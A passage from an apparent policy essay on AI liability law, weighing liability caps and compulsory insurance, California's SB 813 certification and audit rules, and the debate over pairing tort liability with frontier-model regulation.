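A worried advocate could therefore reasonably reject a strict liability bill that didn't require developers to carry insurance, but support the same bill if it did. A sceptic may well do the opposite.

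### Caps and compulsory insurance

A cap on liability, like the one for nuclear operators, ought to be easy to negotiate. Suppose the sceptic puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.001%, the worried advocate puts it at 0.2%, and enough insurance exists to pay for it. A $200 billion cap would excuse the developer from paying the other $800 billion. The sceptic thinks this saves the developer $8 million a year, while the worried advocate thinks it leaves others to bear $1.6 billion a year in expected harm. The sceptic should therefore be willing to give up the cap for a fairly small concession elsewhere, such as keeping ordinary chatbot injuries under negligence.

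He may still insist on a cap if he fears disasters less than court errors, such as a jury wrongly blaming a developer for an epidemic. Both sides could then be sincere and still fail to agree on a price for removing the cap.

Compulsory insurance is harder for a sceptic to accept. On his estimate, $200 billion of cover should cost about $2 million a year. An insurer that puts the annual chance of a disaster at 0.1% would charge at least $200 million, so a sceptical developer would have to pay at least a hundred times what it thought the cover was worth. The worried advocate would value the same cover at $400 million a year and consider a $200 million premium cheap.

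Under a duty to pay for harm, a developer acts on its own estimate of the risk until something goes wrong. Compulsory insurance makes it act on the insurer's estimate instead. A worried advocate wants this because they don't trust a developer to judge its own risk. For a sceptic, it removes much of what made liability attractive. Hanson's proposal includes compulsory insurance, which shows that a sceptic can accept it. But he was trying to design a policy that would work if he was wrong, and a company facing a bill doesn't usually have that aim.

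Durbin and Hawley have mostly presented the AI LEAD Act as a way for parents and other consumers to sue. A parent suing over a chatbot doesn't need its developer to hold $200 billion of insurance. The insurance and the level of any cap matter mainly for catastrophes, which the sceptic and the worried advocate disagree about most.

### What became of California's safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from suits if it meets a set standard. Ball has proposed one for frontier developers. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify companies that chose to take part, and the law would protect certified companies from suits over their customers' misuse. California came close to trying the idea.

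State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered what the law firm Pillsbury calls a "certification shield". The state's attorney general would have authorised private organizations to certify AI models. If somebody then sued over a personal injury or property damage, the developer could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified when the injury happened. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a later version instead made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let claimants prove otherwise, and the legislature then dropped that presumption too.

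The strength of the protection affects how careful a certified developer will be. Suppose its model does $100 million of expected harm a year, and a precaution that the certifier doesn't require would cost $20 million and halve that harm. Suppose also that claimants would recover 50% of the harm under ordinary negligence law, 20% if courts presumed that the developer was careful, and nothing if the certificate was a complete defence. The precaution would then save the developer $25 million, $10 million or nothing in damages, so it would pay for itself only under ordinary negligence law. With either form of protection, the developer would do only what the certifier requires, as Weil expects companies to do under any rulebook.

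A sceptic may accept that loss because a safe harbour cuts the cost of groundless suits. A worried advocate might accept it too, if the certifier's tests were good enough to prevent disasters that no developer could pay for. But developers would choose and pay their certifiers, so a certifier that failed too many models would lose customers to a more lenient one.

By July 2026, the bill no longer contained the shield. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several AI safety groups in favour of the bill and technology trade associations against it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to a proposed seven-member commission, which it said couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The legislature later removed the commission too, and gave its work to an existing state agency.

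Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the law's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The practical change may be small, since developers could already use evidence of careful testing to defend themselves against negligence claims. The law doesn't require audits, and missing one of its standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable. It also doesn't cap damages or require insurance.

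The auditors must be independent of the companies they assess and can't accept fees that depend on the result. Newsom has since ordered the agency to publish its criteria for approving auditors by May 2027, several months before the law's deadline. He also asked for advice by mid-November on placing auditors inside frontier companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. California began with private certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits. It now has voluntary audits without that protection, and the governor is considering stronger rules.

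### Liability instead of regulation, or alongside it

Sacks wants liability so that developers don't need a government's approval. Joe Lonsdale, another technology investor, has made a similar argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with them that AI companies should pay for damage, but objects in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that this is no argument against regulation, since aviation has both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, made the same point about cars, drugs and financial services, which have government standards, independent checks and incident reports as well as liability.

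This disagreement affects how firm the support for liability is. A sceptic who thinks liability is unnecessary may still prefer it to licensing because he expects liability to cost less. If licensing stopped being a serious possibility, he would have less reason to support a liability bill. A worried advocate who wants both policies fears that passing a liability law will give legislators an excuse to do nothing else.

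A person can start with liability and add rules later, as Hawley did. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue, since companies tend to capture the agencies that regulate them. Marcus, who was testifying, replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. Hawley has since supported both liability and rules. The week he introduced the AI LEAD Act, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal also introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department before deployment or pay fines of $1 million a day. Ball, quoted in Reason, called that bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

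Trahan also wants both liability and safety rules. Four months before releasing her liability draft, she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of federal safety rules for companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, explains that the safety draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but keep general state law. Ordinary negligence suits would presumably continue. A state law that made only frontier developers strictly liable would be harder to classify, and developers would have a reason to argue that it regulated development.

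Anthropic, whose chief executive is a prominent worried advocate, has focused on regulation. The draft bill it circulated in October 2026 would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. With a judge's approval, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. A sceptic such as Sacks would see this as the approval regime he wants liability to replace, although it is narrower than licensing every model because the government would need a judge's approval to block one.

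Even the Trump administration hasn't relied on lawsuits alone. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it wouldn't tolerate delays. Incident reports cost little compared with licensing and help victims find out whom to sue, so a reporting rule may be the easiest for both sides to accept alongside liability.

Weil would make tort law the centrepiece of AI governance, while van der Merwe and colleagues would use it mainly to fill the gaps that regulation leaves. But each side agrees with part of the other's case. Weil accepts that liability can't deal with election interference, and would consider government approval of models given strong evidence that a catastrophe would come without warning. Van der Merwe and colleagues value courts' ability to respond to harms that no rule anticipated.

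They still differ over dangers that a developer could pay for but that no regulator has yet identified. Weil relies on developers to look for these dangers because they expect to pay for any they miss. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that courts can guide an industry when a final judgment may take years. Weil can answer that developers needn't wait for a judgment, because they respond to what they expect to pay. But those expectations must be reasonably accurate, and US courts have decided so few AI cases that developers' lawyers can do little more than guess. A strict liability statute would make liability easier to predict by removing the dispute about reasonable care. Weil's case for putting liability at the centre is therefore stronger under a law like Trahan's draft than under the existing law that Sacks and Bessent defend.
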